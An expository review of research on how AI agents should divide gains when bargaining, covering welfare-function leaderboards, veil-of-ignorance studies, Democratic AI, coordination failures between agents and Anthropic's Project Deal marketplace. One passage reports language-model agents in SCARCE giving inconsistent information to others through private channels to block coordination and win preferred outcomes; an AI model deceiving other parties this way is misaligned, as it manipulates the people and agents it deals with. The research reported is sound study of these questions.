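Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 later models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model assigned mathematical and factual questions, one at a time, to twelve smaller models. The researchers treated each question as a work opportunity, so a smaller model counted as better off the more questions it got. They measured efficiency as correct answers relative to cost, and equality as 1 minus the Gini index. They conclude that most of the 20 models have a strong utilitarian tendency, because those models produced very unequal allocations.

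The scores don't fit that conclusion well. A simple rule that always chose among the most cost-effective recipients reached an efficiency of 122, while the best language model reached 69. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, reached 44, barely more than the 39 for a rule that gave each question to whoever had received the fewest, and GPT-5's allocation was much less equal. On the combined score, which multiplies efficiency by equality, random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. The models were shown only the three most recent rounds, so they may simply have been allocating badly. A model that treats an extra mathematics question as no benefit to another model may also still favor some ways of sharing things among people over others.

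The allocations also changed with the prompt. Threats and temptations made them more equal, and a limit on output length made them less equal. A developer who asks a model for a fair rule may therefore get an answer that depends on how the request is worded.

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is more hopeful about models as advisers, because they have absorbed the views of many kinds of people and have no wealth or status of their own to protect. But Neuman denies that a model's recommendation makes a distribution legitimate. A government that must consult the members of a community can't do so by asking a model what they would say.

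### Choosing before you know your place

An experimenter can hide from people which choice would serve their own interests. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people in the UK for five versions of a game in which players earn money by harvesting trees. Each participant joined a group of four, which an AI assistant helped. Computer programs played the other three members without the participant knowing. Some players had fields full of trees, and others had sparse ones.

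Each participant chose one of two rules for the assistant. One was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, and the other was to collect trees "for the players who are most disadvantaged". Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while the others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were about nine times as high behind the veil, and in the next three they were between two and five times as high. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023) reports that almost three quarters of people behind the veil chose to help the worst off. Its description of the same chart gives two incompatible figures, about half that share and almost a quarter, for people who knew which field they had. These people tended to choose whichever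 rule benefited them.

The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so participants had to judge them from bar charts of the harvests. The veil then made no reliable difference. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need words to start reasoning morally. The descriptions may also have led participants toward the kinder answer, since one mentioned disadvantaged players and the other mentioned only trees. A developer who surveys users about a rule should describe it in several ways and check whether the answers change.

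In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were programs, and the veil still made them more likely to help the worst off. No other person could benefit, so some participants may have been protecting themselves against getting a bad field. But in every study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choices predicted those choices much better than their attitudes to risk did. People gave their explanations after choosing, which weakens this comparison, because someone who has just voted to help the disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness.

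After the game, participants learned that they would have a different field in another round, and chose a rule again. The table shows how many participants in the second study kept a rule that had benefited them the first time but would now make them worse off.

| Rule chosen the first time | Chose behind the veil | Knew their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

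This fits Rawls's view that people will stand by what they choose behind a veil, at least when they choose to help the worst off. But the top row could look the same even if the veil changed nobody's convictions. Some people who knew they had a sparse field must have chosen to help the worst off because it benefited them, and they had no reason to keep that choice once it didn't. Nobody behind the veil could have chosen for that reason. Participants also gave up nothing by standing by their choice, because the second round was hypothetical.

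The top row matters to developers whatever the explanation, because people's circumstances change, and a rule that users choose before they know which side they will be on may keep its support longer.

### A high total with a floor

The harvesting game offered only two rules, so anyone who wanted both a large harvest and a decent minimum for each player had to choose whichever rule came closer to that.

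In a series of experiments that began in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had small groups of students discuss how to distribute income before they knew what their own income would be. Most groups chose to maximize the average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income.

Moore and colleagues also cite experiments by the philosopher Justin Bruner, in which participants preferred the distribution with the highest total to the one best for the least advantaged. Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported in 2019 that veil-of-ignorance reasoning made people more likely to favour the greater good. They asked participants to imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected, which is Harsanyi's version of the veil rather than Rawls's.

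These results are compatible with the health-department survey. Suppose one proposal gives 51 to each of three groups and another gives 50, 101 and 101. The first has the higher minimum, but the second has both the higher sum and the higher product, so a person who chooses the second could be maximising either. People who turned down the proposal with outcomes of 1, 101 and 101 may have wanted a high total, provided no group fell below some floor. Any floor above 1 and up to 51 rules out that proposal and leaves the equal one as the best option.

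Maximising the total gain with a guaranteed minimum for each side can lead to a different deal than maximising the product of the gains. In the supermarket example, deal X gives gains of 9 and 1, and deal Y gives 5 and 4. If there were also a deal Z with gains of 8 and 2, an agent that maximises the total but guarantees each side at least 2 would choose Z, which has a total of 10 against 9 for Y. An agent that maximises the product would choose Y, which has a product of 20 against 16 for Z.

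A floor is easy to explain to customers, but the developer has to decide how high to set it, and the agent's choices depend on that number. With a floor of 2, an agent would choose gains of 2 and 2 over gains of 100 and 1.9. It would give no weight to how gains above the floor are divided.

The students' income floor also had a different purpose, which was to protect people from poverty. A minimum gain from one contract might go to a firm that is already rich. To apply the students' idea directly, an agent would need to know how much its principal and the other party have to live on.

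### A rule that learned from votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. Groups of four people played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three all received the same amount, which was 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each. Every player decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

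The researchers compared three familiar rules. The first divides the fund equally. The second gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. The third pays by effort, meaning the fraction of their own coins that players contribute, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as one who gives 10 out of 10.

Suppose one player has 10 coins and the others have 2 each. The table shows how many coins the rich player and each poorer player end up with, including any they kept.

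| Rule | Everyone contributes everything | Only the poorer players contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.4 and 6.4 | 12.4 and 2.4 |
| 1.6 times own contribution | 16 and 3.2 | 10 and 3.2 |
| Payment by effort | 6.4 and 6.4 | 10 and 3.2 |

If everyone contributes everything, the group ends up with 25.6 coins under every rule, but the rule affects how much players contribute. Under equal shares and under payment by effort, the rich player does better by contributing nothing. In the experiments, contributions fell over time under equal shares and rose when players got back 1.6 times what they put in. Under payment by effort, the poorer players learned to contribute more, but the rich player didn't.

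To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. A second AI system then divided the fund in many simulated games between these networks. Each simulated player compared its payouts with those it received under a rival rule and voted for one of the two. The system used reinforcement learning to adjust its rule to win more of these votes. The researchers tested the resulting rule on new people, used data from those games to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

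The system was trained to maximise the sum of players' votes instead of the sum of their coins, and each player had one vote however much they gained. The researchers had found that people's votes depended most on their payout relative to the coins they started with, so they built this into the simulated voters. When a vote was close, an extra coin for a player who started with 2 therefore raised expected support five times as much as an extra coin for a player who started with 10. This pushed the system strongly towards favouring poorer players, even though equality was not part of the training target.

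The rule it learned resembles payment by effort, except that players who contribute less than about half of their coins get almost nothing back. It therefore reduces the initial inequality and penalizes free riders.

New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

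| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| 1.6 times own contribution | 60.8% |
| Payment by effort | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were former players who had about an hour of training and earned £2 for each vote. They gave less than the learned rule did to poorer players who contributed most of what they had. Payment by effort was the hardest alternative for the learned rule to beat. When the players' starting coins were most unequal, the learned rule won only 47.4% of the votes against it, which is not reliably different from half.

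*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work in which researchers no longer needed hand-designed rivals. They started with a random rule, had people vote between two versions of it, trained a better rule on those votes and repeated the process. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

### When the majority wants more

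Three of the four players in the investment game were usually poorer than the fourth, so they could have voted for a rule that took the fourth player's money. The system trained on simulated selfish players learned a similar rule, which paid mainly the three poorer players when endowments were unequal. When real people played under this rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and all four players ended up worse off.

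So the rich player's protection came from being able to withhold coins. Majority voting gives little protection to people without that power. Suppose four people vote on how to divide a fixed $100. An equal division of $25 each loses by three votes to one against a proposal that gives three of them $33 each and the fourth $1. That proposal loses to one that gives $40 each to two of those three, nothing to the third, and $20 to the person who was getting $1. Every division loses to some other, because a majority can always take one person's money and share it among themselves. If everyone votes for whichever division gives them more money, there is no most popular division for a developer to train on.

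Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as they usually do in society. That reasoning doesn't apply when the minority is poorer, for example when a few small farmers sell to thousands of well-paid customers. The researchers suggest adding protection for minorities to the training target, as many countries do by law. The developer would then have to choose which protections to add, and couldn't justify them by the vote alone.

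Popular opinion may matter because people's judgements are evidence of what is fair, or because people have a right to decide on rules that affect them. Someone with nothing to gain from a rule can give good evidence about its fairness but has no special right to choose it. The Americans who advised the imaginary health department, for example, have no authority over a contract between a supermarket and a bakery. The players in the investment game had a better claim to choose their own rule, but they voted largely according to how well it had paid them.

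Neuman treats people's preferences as evidence but not as the final standard, because a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, and people may have adapted their preferences to unjust conditions. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, agree that majority support doesn't make a principle right. They still see good reasons to study public opinion, because a democratic government can't put a theory of justice into practice without enough public support, and the intuitions of well-paid professors may also be biased.

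The survey evidence they review raises problems for most of the rules a developer might choose. Many people reject the principle that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as the richer one stays ahead. Prioritarianism depends on this principle. People also distinguish between income from effort and income from luck. The sum, the product and the minimum ignore this distinction because they depend only on what each party gets, whereas payment by effort is based on it. In the bakery's case, people might want to know who did the work or took the risks before judging the deal.

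Schokkaert and Tarroux also find that people choose differently behind a veil than when they act as a planner for others, so a developer who wants to follow public opinion must decide which of these roles to put people in. Answers to even a simple question can mislead developers about what people value. In surveys from the 1990s, East and West Germans wanted the same amount of inequality, but East Germans wanted more redistribution. They also believed that existing pay was more unequal, so their greater support for redistribution doesn't necessarily mean that they valued equality more.

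People may also stop answering honestly once they know that their answers will train an agent. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants could try to steer the rule in their own favour. The developer decides whom to ask, and the participants in all three main studies came from the UK or the US. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), two of the researchers behind the harvesting game say that such experiments can't settle the principles for AI on their own, and that settling them requires democratically legitimate means.

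Suppose a marketplace has 900 buyers and 100 sellers, and lets them vote on how its agents should divide the gain from each sale. Under simple majority rule, the buyers can give themselves nearly all of it, as long as the sellers don't leave. The marketplace could instead require a majority on each side. The sellers would then have a veto, and the result would depend on what happens if no rule passes. If sales stop until the two sides agree, whichever side can wait longer has the advantage. People who both buy and sell have less reason to vote for a one-sided rule, as do people who vote before they know whether they will be buyers or sellers.

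## Bach or Stravinsky: agents trained on different rules

A marketplace can hold such a vote because it runs the agents on both sides. But when a buyer and a seller bring agents from different developers, each agent follows the rule its developer chose. Researchers already use different rules. Clifton and Riché train agents on the sum of the payoffs in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (working draft, 2020), while *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the Nash product as its benchmark.

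Stastny and colleagues study what happens when such agents meet. Their main example is an unequal version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Each chooses a concert without knowing the other's choice. If both choose Bach, the first person gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing.

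An agent trained to maximize the sum of the payoffs would choose Bach, by 5 to 4, while one trained to maximize the smaller payoff would choose Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. The Nash product is 4 at either concert, but the two people can raise it to 4.5 by tossing a fair coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. No other odds give a higher product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule leads to the same coin toss, because each person then gets, on average, three quarters of their best possible payoff.

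If the first person's agent maximises the sum and the second person's agent maximises the minimum, one goes to Bach, the other to Stravinsky, and both people get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma because neither agent is trying to exploit the other and neither gains from the failure to coordinate.

If the payoffs were (3, 2) at Bach and (2, 3) at Stravinsky, the agents could choose by flipping a coin they can both see. Each person would get 2.5 on average, which is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. In the unequal game, the right choice depends on which impartial welfare function is used.

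### Tit-for-tat agents with a chosen rule

For their experiments, Stastny and colleagues adapted Lerer and Peysakhovich's algorithm, which originally maximised the summed payoff. The developer picks a welfare function and trains two ways of behaving. The cooperative one maximises that function, assuming the partner does the same. The punishing one minimises the partner's reward. During play, the agent compares what the partner's actions earned with what the cooperative actions would have earned. If the partner has gained too much by deviating, the agent punishes it for a while and then cooperates again.

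The researchers used two welfare functions. One was the sum of the agents' rewards, and the other was an inequality-averse function that subtracts a penalty for the gap between their recent rewards. They trained agents in separate runs and then paired them, as would happen if two companies deployed agents without consulting each other.

A pair's score is the higher of its results under the two welfare functions, each measured from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (the best possible outcome), so that neither rule is favoured. A pair therefore scores 1 if it does as well as possible under either function, so meeting at either concert would count as a full success and only missing each other would count as failure.

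In two games with a single cooperative outcome, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the repeated concert game and a second bargaining game, pairs trained on the same rule did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs trained on different rules did much worse.

In the second game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. One is a shared coin, which they can take only by stepping on it together, and which benefits one agent more. The other is red or blue, and only the agent of that colour can take it. Their combined payoff is highest if they always take the shared coin. The inequality-averse rule lets the agent that benefits less sometimes take a coin of its own colour. The table gives the scores of separately trained pairs, including flexible agents that can follow either rule.

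| First agent's rule | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequality-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Pairs trained on different rules scored 0.12 when the disadvantaged agent was inequality-averse and 0.92 when it was trained on the sum. This is probably because an inequality-averse agent on the disadvantaged side sometimes takes its own coin, which a partner trained on the sum treats as defection. A disadvantaged agent trained on the sum keeps going for the shared coin, which gives its partner little to punish. Stastny and colleagues confirm that agents in this game sometimes punished a partner for following an impartial rule. An agent acting for a poorer principal could thus be punished for asking for a fairer share, even if its partner's developer only wanted to deter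 cheating.

In the concert game, agents trained on different rules keep going to different concerts because neither has learned to do anything else. They don't punish each other for the difference, since nobody gains by going to the wrong concert.

Agents trained without a welfare function can also fail to coordinate. The researchers tested LOLA, an algorithm in which each agent pursues its own reward but accounts for how its behaviour changes what the other learns. Different training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet. Training an agent on a welfare function doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In the concert game, some tit-for-tat agents trained on the sum learned to meet at Stravinsky, and the researchers discarded them. A company that didn't check for this would have deployed an agent that followed a rule the company hadn't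 chosen.

### Flexible agents and stubborn ones

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a norm-adaptive agent, which has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. It starts with any of them. If its partner seems to be following another rule in the set, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that none of its rules can explain. In the concert game, two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common.

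In the coin game, making the first agent flexible raised the worst score in the table from 0.12 to 0.91, and making only the second agent flexible raised it to 0.69. But a pair is scored as successful whichever rule it ends up following, so the score doesn't show which agent changed its rule. A flexible agent changes its rule until it matches its partner's, and a stubborn partner never changes, so the pair always ends up with the stubborn agent's rule.

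Suppose each developer in the concert game must decide whether its agent will insist on its principal's favourite concert or be flexible. Ignoring the few concerts they miss before they coordinate, the average payoffs are as follows, with the first person's listed first.

| | Second agent insists on Stravinsky | Second agent is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First agent insists on Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
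| First agent is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If one developer builds a stubborn agent, the other does best to build a flexible one, and vice versa. This is a game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Building a flexible agent makes agreement more likely, but it also gives the other developer a reason to build a stubborn one.

A better algorithm can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose two agents that go to Bach together are in equilibrium, so neither person could do better by sending a different agent, and suppose the same is true of two agents that go to Stravinsky. If the first person's Bach agent then meets the second person's Stravinsky agent, the first person can't get more than 2, because no agent gets more than that against this Stravinsky agent. The second person can't get more than 1, because no agent gets more than that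 against this Bach agent. To improve on (2, 1), at least one developer has to use an agent that some partner could exploit. Stastny and colleagues note that this limit applies even if the agents can talk to each other.

The developer who moves first may have an advantage. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a "commitment race". A driver in Chicken can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, so both have reason to do it early, but if both do it at once, they crash. A company could do something similar by announcing that its agents accept only deals with the highest total, and that it has no way to override them. Transparency could help by letting a company see its rival's commitment before making its own, or it could make the race worse, because a commitment is more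 effective when others can see it.

Flexible agents may also lead people to bargain harder. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people consistently proposed fair trades, although nothing in the experiment rewarded fairness. The researchers suggest this may change once people realise they are facing a language model that tends to concede. They also worry that repeatedly bargaining with agents that extract as much as possible could weaken people's norms of fairness.

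### Agents that learn which rule pays

An agent can also learn from experience which welfare function to use. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes Welfare Function Search and tests it on Chicken. Many learning algorithms choose a strategy assuming that the partner will adapt to it. In Chicken, such an agent drives straight and expects the other driver to swerve, which would earn it 1. When two of these agents meet, both drive straight and lose 100.

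Welfare Function Search gives the agent three possible targets: its own reward, the smaller of the two rewards, or the smallest possible gap between them. The agent plays many episodes, picking one target at the start of each, and gradually favours the targets under which its own reward has been highest.

The agent learned to pursue its own reward and drove straight when it played against a simple learner that adapts to its partner. When it played against a copy of itself, it gave up that target and used a mixture of the other two, and both agents did far better than if they had crashed. In another of the researchers' games, a player does better with a fair target, maximising the smaller of the two rewards, whatever the other player does. If both maximise their own reward, each loses 30. If only one does so, it loses 6.24 and the other loses 11.24. If both use the fair target, neither loses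 anything.

A selfish developer can therefore have good reason to train an agent on a fair rule. But an agent that follows a fair rule out of self-interest will drop it when it meets a partner that can't retaliate. The simple learner got worse treatment than the copy only because it was easier to exploit. Stastny and colleagues' flexible agent gives way to stubborn partners, and this agent takes advantage of compliant ones, so in both cases the division depends on bargaining power. Learning the right target also takes many episodes, which is practical in a simulation but not for two firms negotiating a single contract.

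### When the principals disagree about the facts

So far, the agents have agreed about what each choice leads to. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who share one machine but have different beliefs. He proves that maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their payoffs is generally not Pareto-optimal when each party judges the outcome by its own beliefs.

In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values the whole cake at 30, half of it at 20 and none of it at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 90% of 30, which is 27, so both prefer this bet to the split.

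No fixed weights produce this behaviour. If Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Above that range she always gets all of it, and below it Bob does. At exactly a third or two thirds, two of these choices tie, but even then the robot can't give Alice and Bob an expected 27 each.

Critch shows that the robot must instead multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot has observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes ½ × 0.9 and Bob's becomes ½ × 0.1, so Alice has 90% of the total weight. This is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If they had been only 60% sure of their predictions, Alice would have had 60% of the weight and the robot would have split the cake. Splitting is better in that case because a 60% chance of 30 is worth 18, less than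 the 20 from sharing. When the parties agree on all the probabilities, their relative weights never change, and the result is the weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem.

Developers should hesitate to treat this result as advice. Whatever colour the cake looks, the bet produces a total of 30, compared with 40 from sharing, and leaves one person with nothing. Someone who thought both colours equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each, 5 less than if they shared. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and many doubt that the Pareto principle should apply to it. But if Alice and Bob understand the bet and insist on it, a robot that refuses overrules both of its principals.

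Shifting weights also favour whoever has better information. Suppose two companies share an agent and start with equal weights. Each day, the first company gives a probability of 60% to the event that then happens, and the second gives it 50%. The ratio of their weights grows by a factor of 1.2 a day and reaches about 38 to 1 after 20 days. A large firm that can afford better forecasts would gradually gain control of the agent. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them, and he lists trade in information as a problem for later work. His theorem also doesn't fix the starting weights, so a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto-optimal too.

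Agents that share a welfare function can still reach a bad outcome if their beliefs differ. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, gives the example of a threat that may be a bluff. Suppose that the target would lose 4 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 40% likely to be real. If the threatener believes that the target puts this probability at 50%, it expects the threat to work and commits to carrying it out if the target refuses. If the target actually puts the probability at 30%, it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which harms both sides.

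### The case for a common rule

Going to different concerts is worse by every standard than meeting at either one. Someone who cares only about the total would prefer 4 at Stravinsky to 0, and someone who cares only about the worse-off person would prefer 1 at Bach to 0. It may therefore matter more that developers use the same rule than that they use the best one, just as it matters more that all drivers keep to the same side of the road than which side they use.

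The concert game shows when a developer should give up its preferred rule. Suppose a fraction q of the agents that its agent will meet maximise the minimum and the rest maximise the sum. A developer who values the total can expect 5(1 − q) if its agent follows the sum and 4q if its agent follows the minimum, so it should switch if q exceeds five ninths. A developer who values the minimum can expect 2q from its own rule and 1 − q from the sum, so it should switch if q is below a third. When q is between a third and five ninths, each developer does best by its own standard if it keeps its own rule, so the disagreement can persist.

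The argument is strongest when failure does great harm and is final. If the two people will have 100 chances to attend a concert, the second person gets a total payoff of 100 by going to Bach every time. Holding out for Stravinsky is better if the first person gives in after fewer than 50 missed concerts. The first person faces the same limit, because going to Stravinsky instead of Bach also halves that person's payoff. In practice, whoever would be hurt more by missing 50 concerts will give in first.

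Similarly, the bakery might prefer a few failed negotiations to a standard under which every agent maximises the sum. It would lose some deals while the supermarket's agent adjusted, but under the standard it could gain 1 instead of 4 on every contract for years.

In recent experiments, language-model agents have settled on shared rules without a developer imposing one. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents negotiated over scheduling and argued about which principle applied. One agent demanded first place because its deadline was five seconds away. Another objected to using the order of arrival, which it called "not a merit signal". Some groups agreed unanimously on a schedule. But agents also gave inconsistent information to two others at once in private channels, which let them block coordination among the others or get the outcome they preferred. A rule that emerges this way may reflect which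 agent was best at manipulating the discussion.

Agents may also agree too quickly on a crude rule. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of language models shared resources for projects with different needs. Both agents asked for the same amount of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. The researchers think the agents used equal division as a shortcut to avoid finding out what each needed. But the shortcut did no visible harm in the rest of those rounds, and an equal split may still be better than a failed negotiation.

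### Who sets the standard

A developer with most of the market can set the standard on its own, because incompatibility hurts smaller developers more than it hurts the large one. If most of its customers are large buyers, it has a commercial reason to choose a rule that suits them. An agent that reaches the market early and won't change its rule can also set the standard, if later agents are flexible enough to adapt to it.

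If nobody sets the standard deliberately, agents may converge on whatever is easiest to learn. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes a focal point, an outcome that stands out from the alternatives, as the equilibrium that a particular population finds easiest to learn. That equilibrium might be the one the agents happen to find first. Being easy to find doesn't make an outcome fair to the people who do worse under it.

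The need for a common rule is therefore a reason to adopt some standard, but it can't justify the particular standard that a powerful company proposes. Clifton and Riché treat the choice of welfare function as an ethical judgement and leave it to the human principals, who agree on a function before they deploy their agents. Each agent then maximises that function and punishes deviations for a limited time, so that neither principal gains by secretly sending a more selfish agent. This addresses the exploitation of flexible agents only if the agents can detect cheating. Clifton and Riché's agents use a statistical test of whether the partner's actions look like those of a cooperative learner.

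An alternative is to check the deals instead of the agents. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that training alone can't reliably make an agent follow a fairness norm, and that developers should enforce the norm while the agent is running. The earlier experiments it cites are mixed, since some training methods destroyed equal treatment and others restored it. Still, a marketplace operator who rejected deals outside an agreed range wouldn't need to know how each developer trained its agents.

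### The same rule, different choices

Even a universal rule wouldn't always determine what two agents should do. In the version of the concert game with payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3), the smaller payoff is 2 at either concert. Levi and colleagues point out that two agents that maximise the minimum payoff therefore have no basis for choosing between the concerts, and may go to different ones.

Levi and colleagues suggest that the agents minimise the gap between their payoffs instead. Each agent then independently goes to its principal's favourite concert with a probability of 60%. They meet only 48% of the time and get 1.2 each on average. These payoffs are equal, but each principal would have got 2 if the agents had met at the concert that principal liked less. If both agents chose the concert using the same coin flip, they would average 2.5 each, so in this game they gain more from a shared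 coin than from a more egalitarian welfare function.

Agents trained on the Nash product also need the coin. Without it, the product in the unequal game is 4 at both concerts, so they have no reason to prefer either. With it, each agent does best to follow the result as long as the other does, which game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses this idea to explain how social norms can emerge. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) has two selfish agents agree on a shared lottery over their joint plans, and compares the odds that four bargaining rules produce.

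The agents would still have to agree on the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they fail to meet. If the second person's alternative were a quiet evening at home worth 0.5, the product of their gains would be highest with a 25% chance of Bach instead of 50%. If the evening at home were worth 1, they would always go to Stravinsky. Two agents that both maximise the product could therefore propose different odds because they assume different disagreement points. A workable standard has to specify the welfare function, how agents measure gains, which disagreement point they use and how they break ties.

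### Making disagreement cheaper

If the parties can't agree on a rule, they may still agree on how to make failed bargaining less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, is working on what it calls safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with.

Clifton's agenda includes the simple example of a simulated war. Suppose that two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each of them, that the first has a 70% chance of winning a war, and that a war would destroy 2 units of value for each side. Fighting gives them 5 and 1 on average. If both trust a simulator that gives the same odds, they can let it draw the winner and get 7 and 3 on average, without having to agree on what would be fair. But the stronger country keeps its whole advantage, so anyone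 who thinks military strength shouldn't affect the division will still consider the result unjust, even though it avoids the losses of war.

Making failure less harmful could also make the parties more demanding. A country that no longer fears a war may refuse a compromise it would have accepted before, and its opponent may then prefer not to take part in the simulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying which commitments would prevent this, such as a commitment to make the same demands one would have made if the other side had refused to take part. The parties may also prefer different safe improvements. Each country could insist on the simulator that rates its own army more highly, and they would then have to bargain over which one to use.

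## Project Deal: a market in which some people had weaker agents

Two agents that follow the same rule can still differ in ability. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what such a difference costs the people they represent. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office who had belongings to sell, gave each of them $100 to spend, and let agents built on its Claude models do all the trading.

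Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Their answers shaped their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, an office chat system, without consulting anyone. The goods included a snowboard, a broken folding bike and 19 ping-pong balls.

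Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods their agents had traded in it. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real only after rating the results.

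### What the weaker model cost

| | Opus users compared with Haiku users |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher |

The first three differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the last two could be. A couple of dollars matters when the median item sells for $12, and some gaps were much larger. The same seller sold the broken bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. The average participant made fewer than six deals per market, so two more or fewer is a large difference.

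The participants hardly noticed the difference between the agents. They rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the bundles of goods they had bought and sold, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic warns that people with worse agents may not realise they are worse off.

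The fairness ratings are weaker evidence of this than they seem. If one end of the scale means unfair to the buyer and the other means unfair to the seller, a deal that cheats the buyer and one that cheats the seller average out to 4. Haiku users lost money in both roles, so the average could have been near 4 even if people had noticed every bad price. The rankings don't have this problem, but 28 people are too few to reveal a moderate preference.

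The experiment was a pilot in which volunteers from one company traded with colleagues, using money their employer had given them. The organisers didn't try to make the market competitive. Random assignment makes the comparison between the models fairly reliable, but the price estimates cover only completed deals. If Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, those estimates may overstate how much better they were at haggling.

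### A higher price and a missed deal

A lamp might be worth $5 to its owner and $19 to a buyer. The table shows their gains if the lamp sells at the median price, if it sells for $2.68 more, and if it doesn't sell.

| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold for $12 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 49 | 7 |
| Sold for $14.68 | 9.68 | 4.32 | 14 | 41.8 | 4.32 |
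| Not sold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller and leaves their combined payoff unchanged. Agents trained on the combined payoff therefore learn not to miss a sale, but they don't learn to avoid a bad price. If such an agent meets one that bargains for the best price for its own principal, it can give away its principal's whole gain without losing any reward.

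Even the missed deals may not have reduced the total by much. If a Haiku agent loses the bike to a quicker Opus agent, the bike still sells. The agents made 782 deals across the four markets: 186 in the real market and an average of 199 in the three practice markets, two of which included Haiku agents. The deals that Haiku users missed may mostly have gone to Opus users. The total would then fall only if the goods went to people who valued them less.

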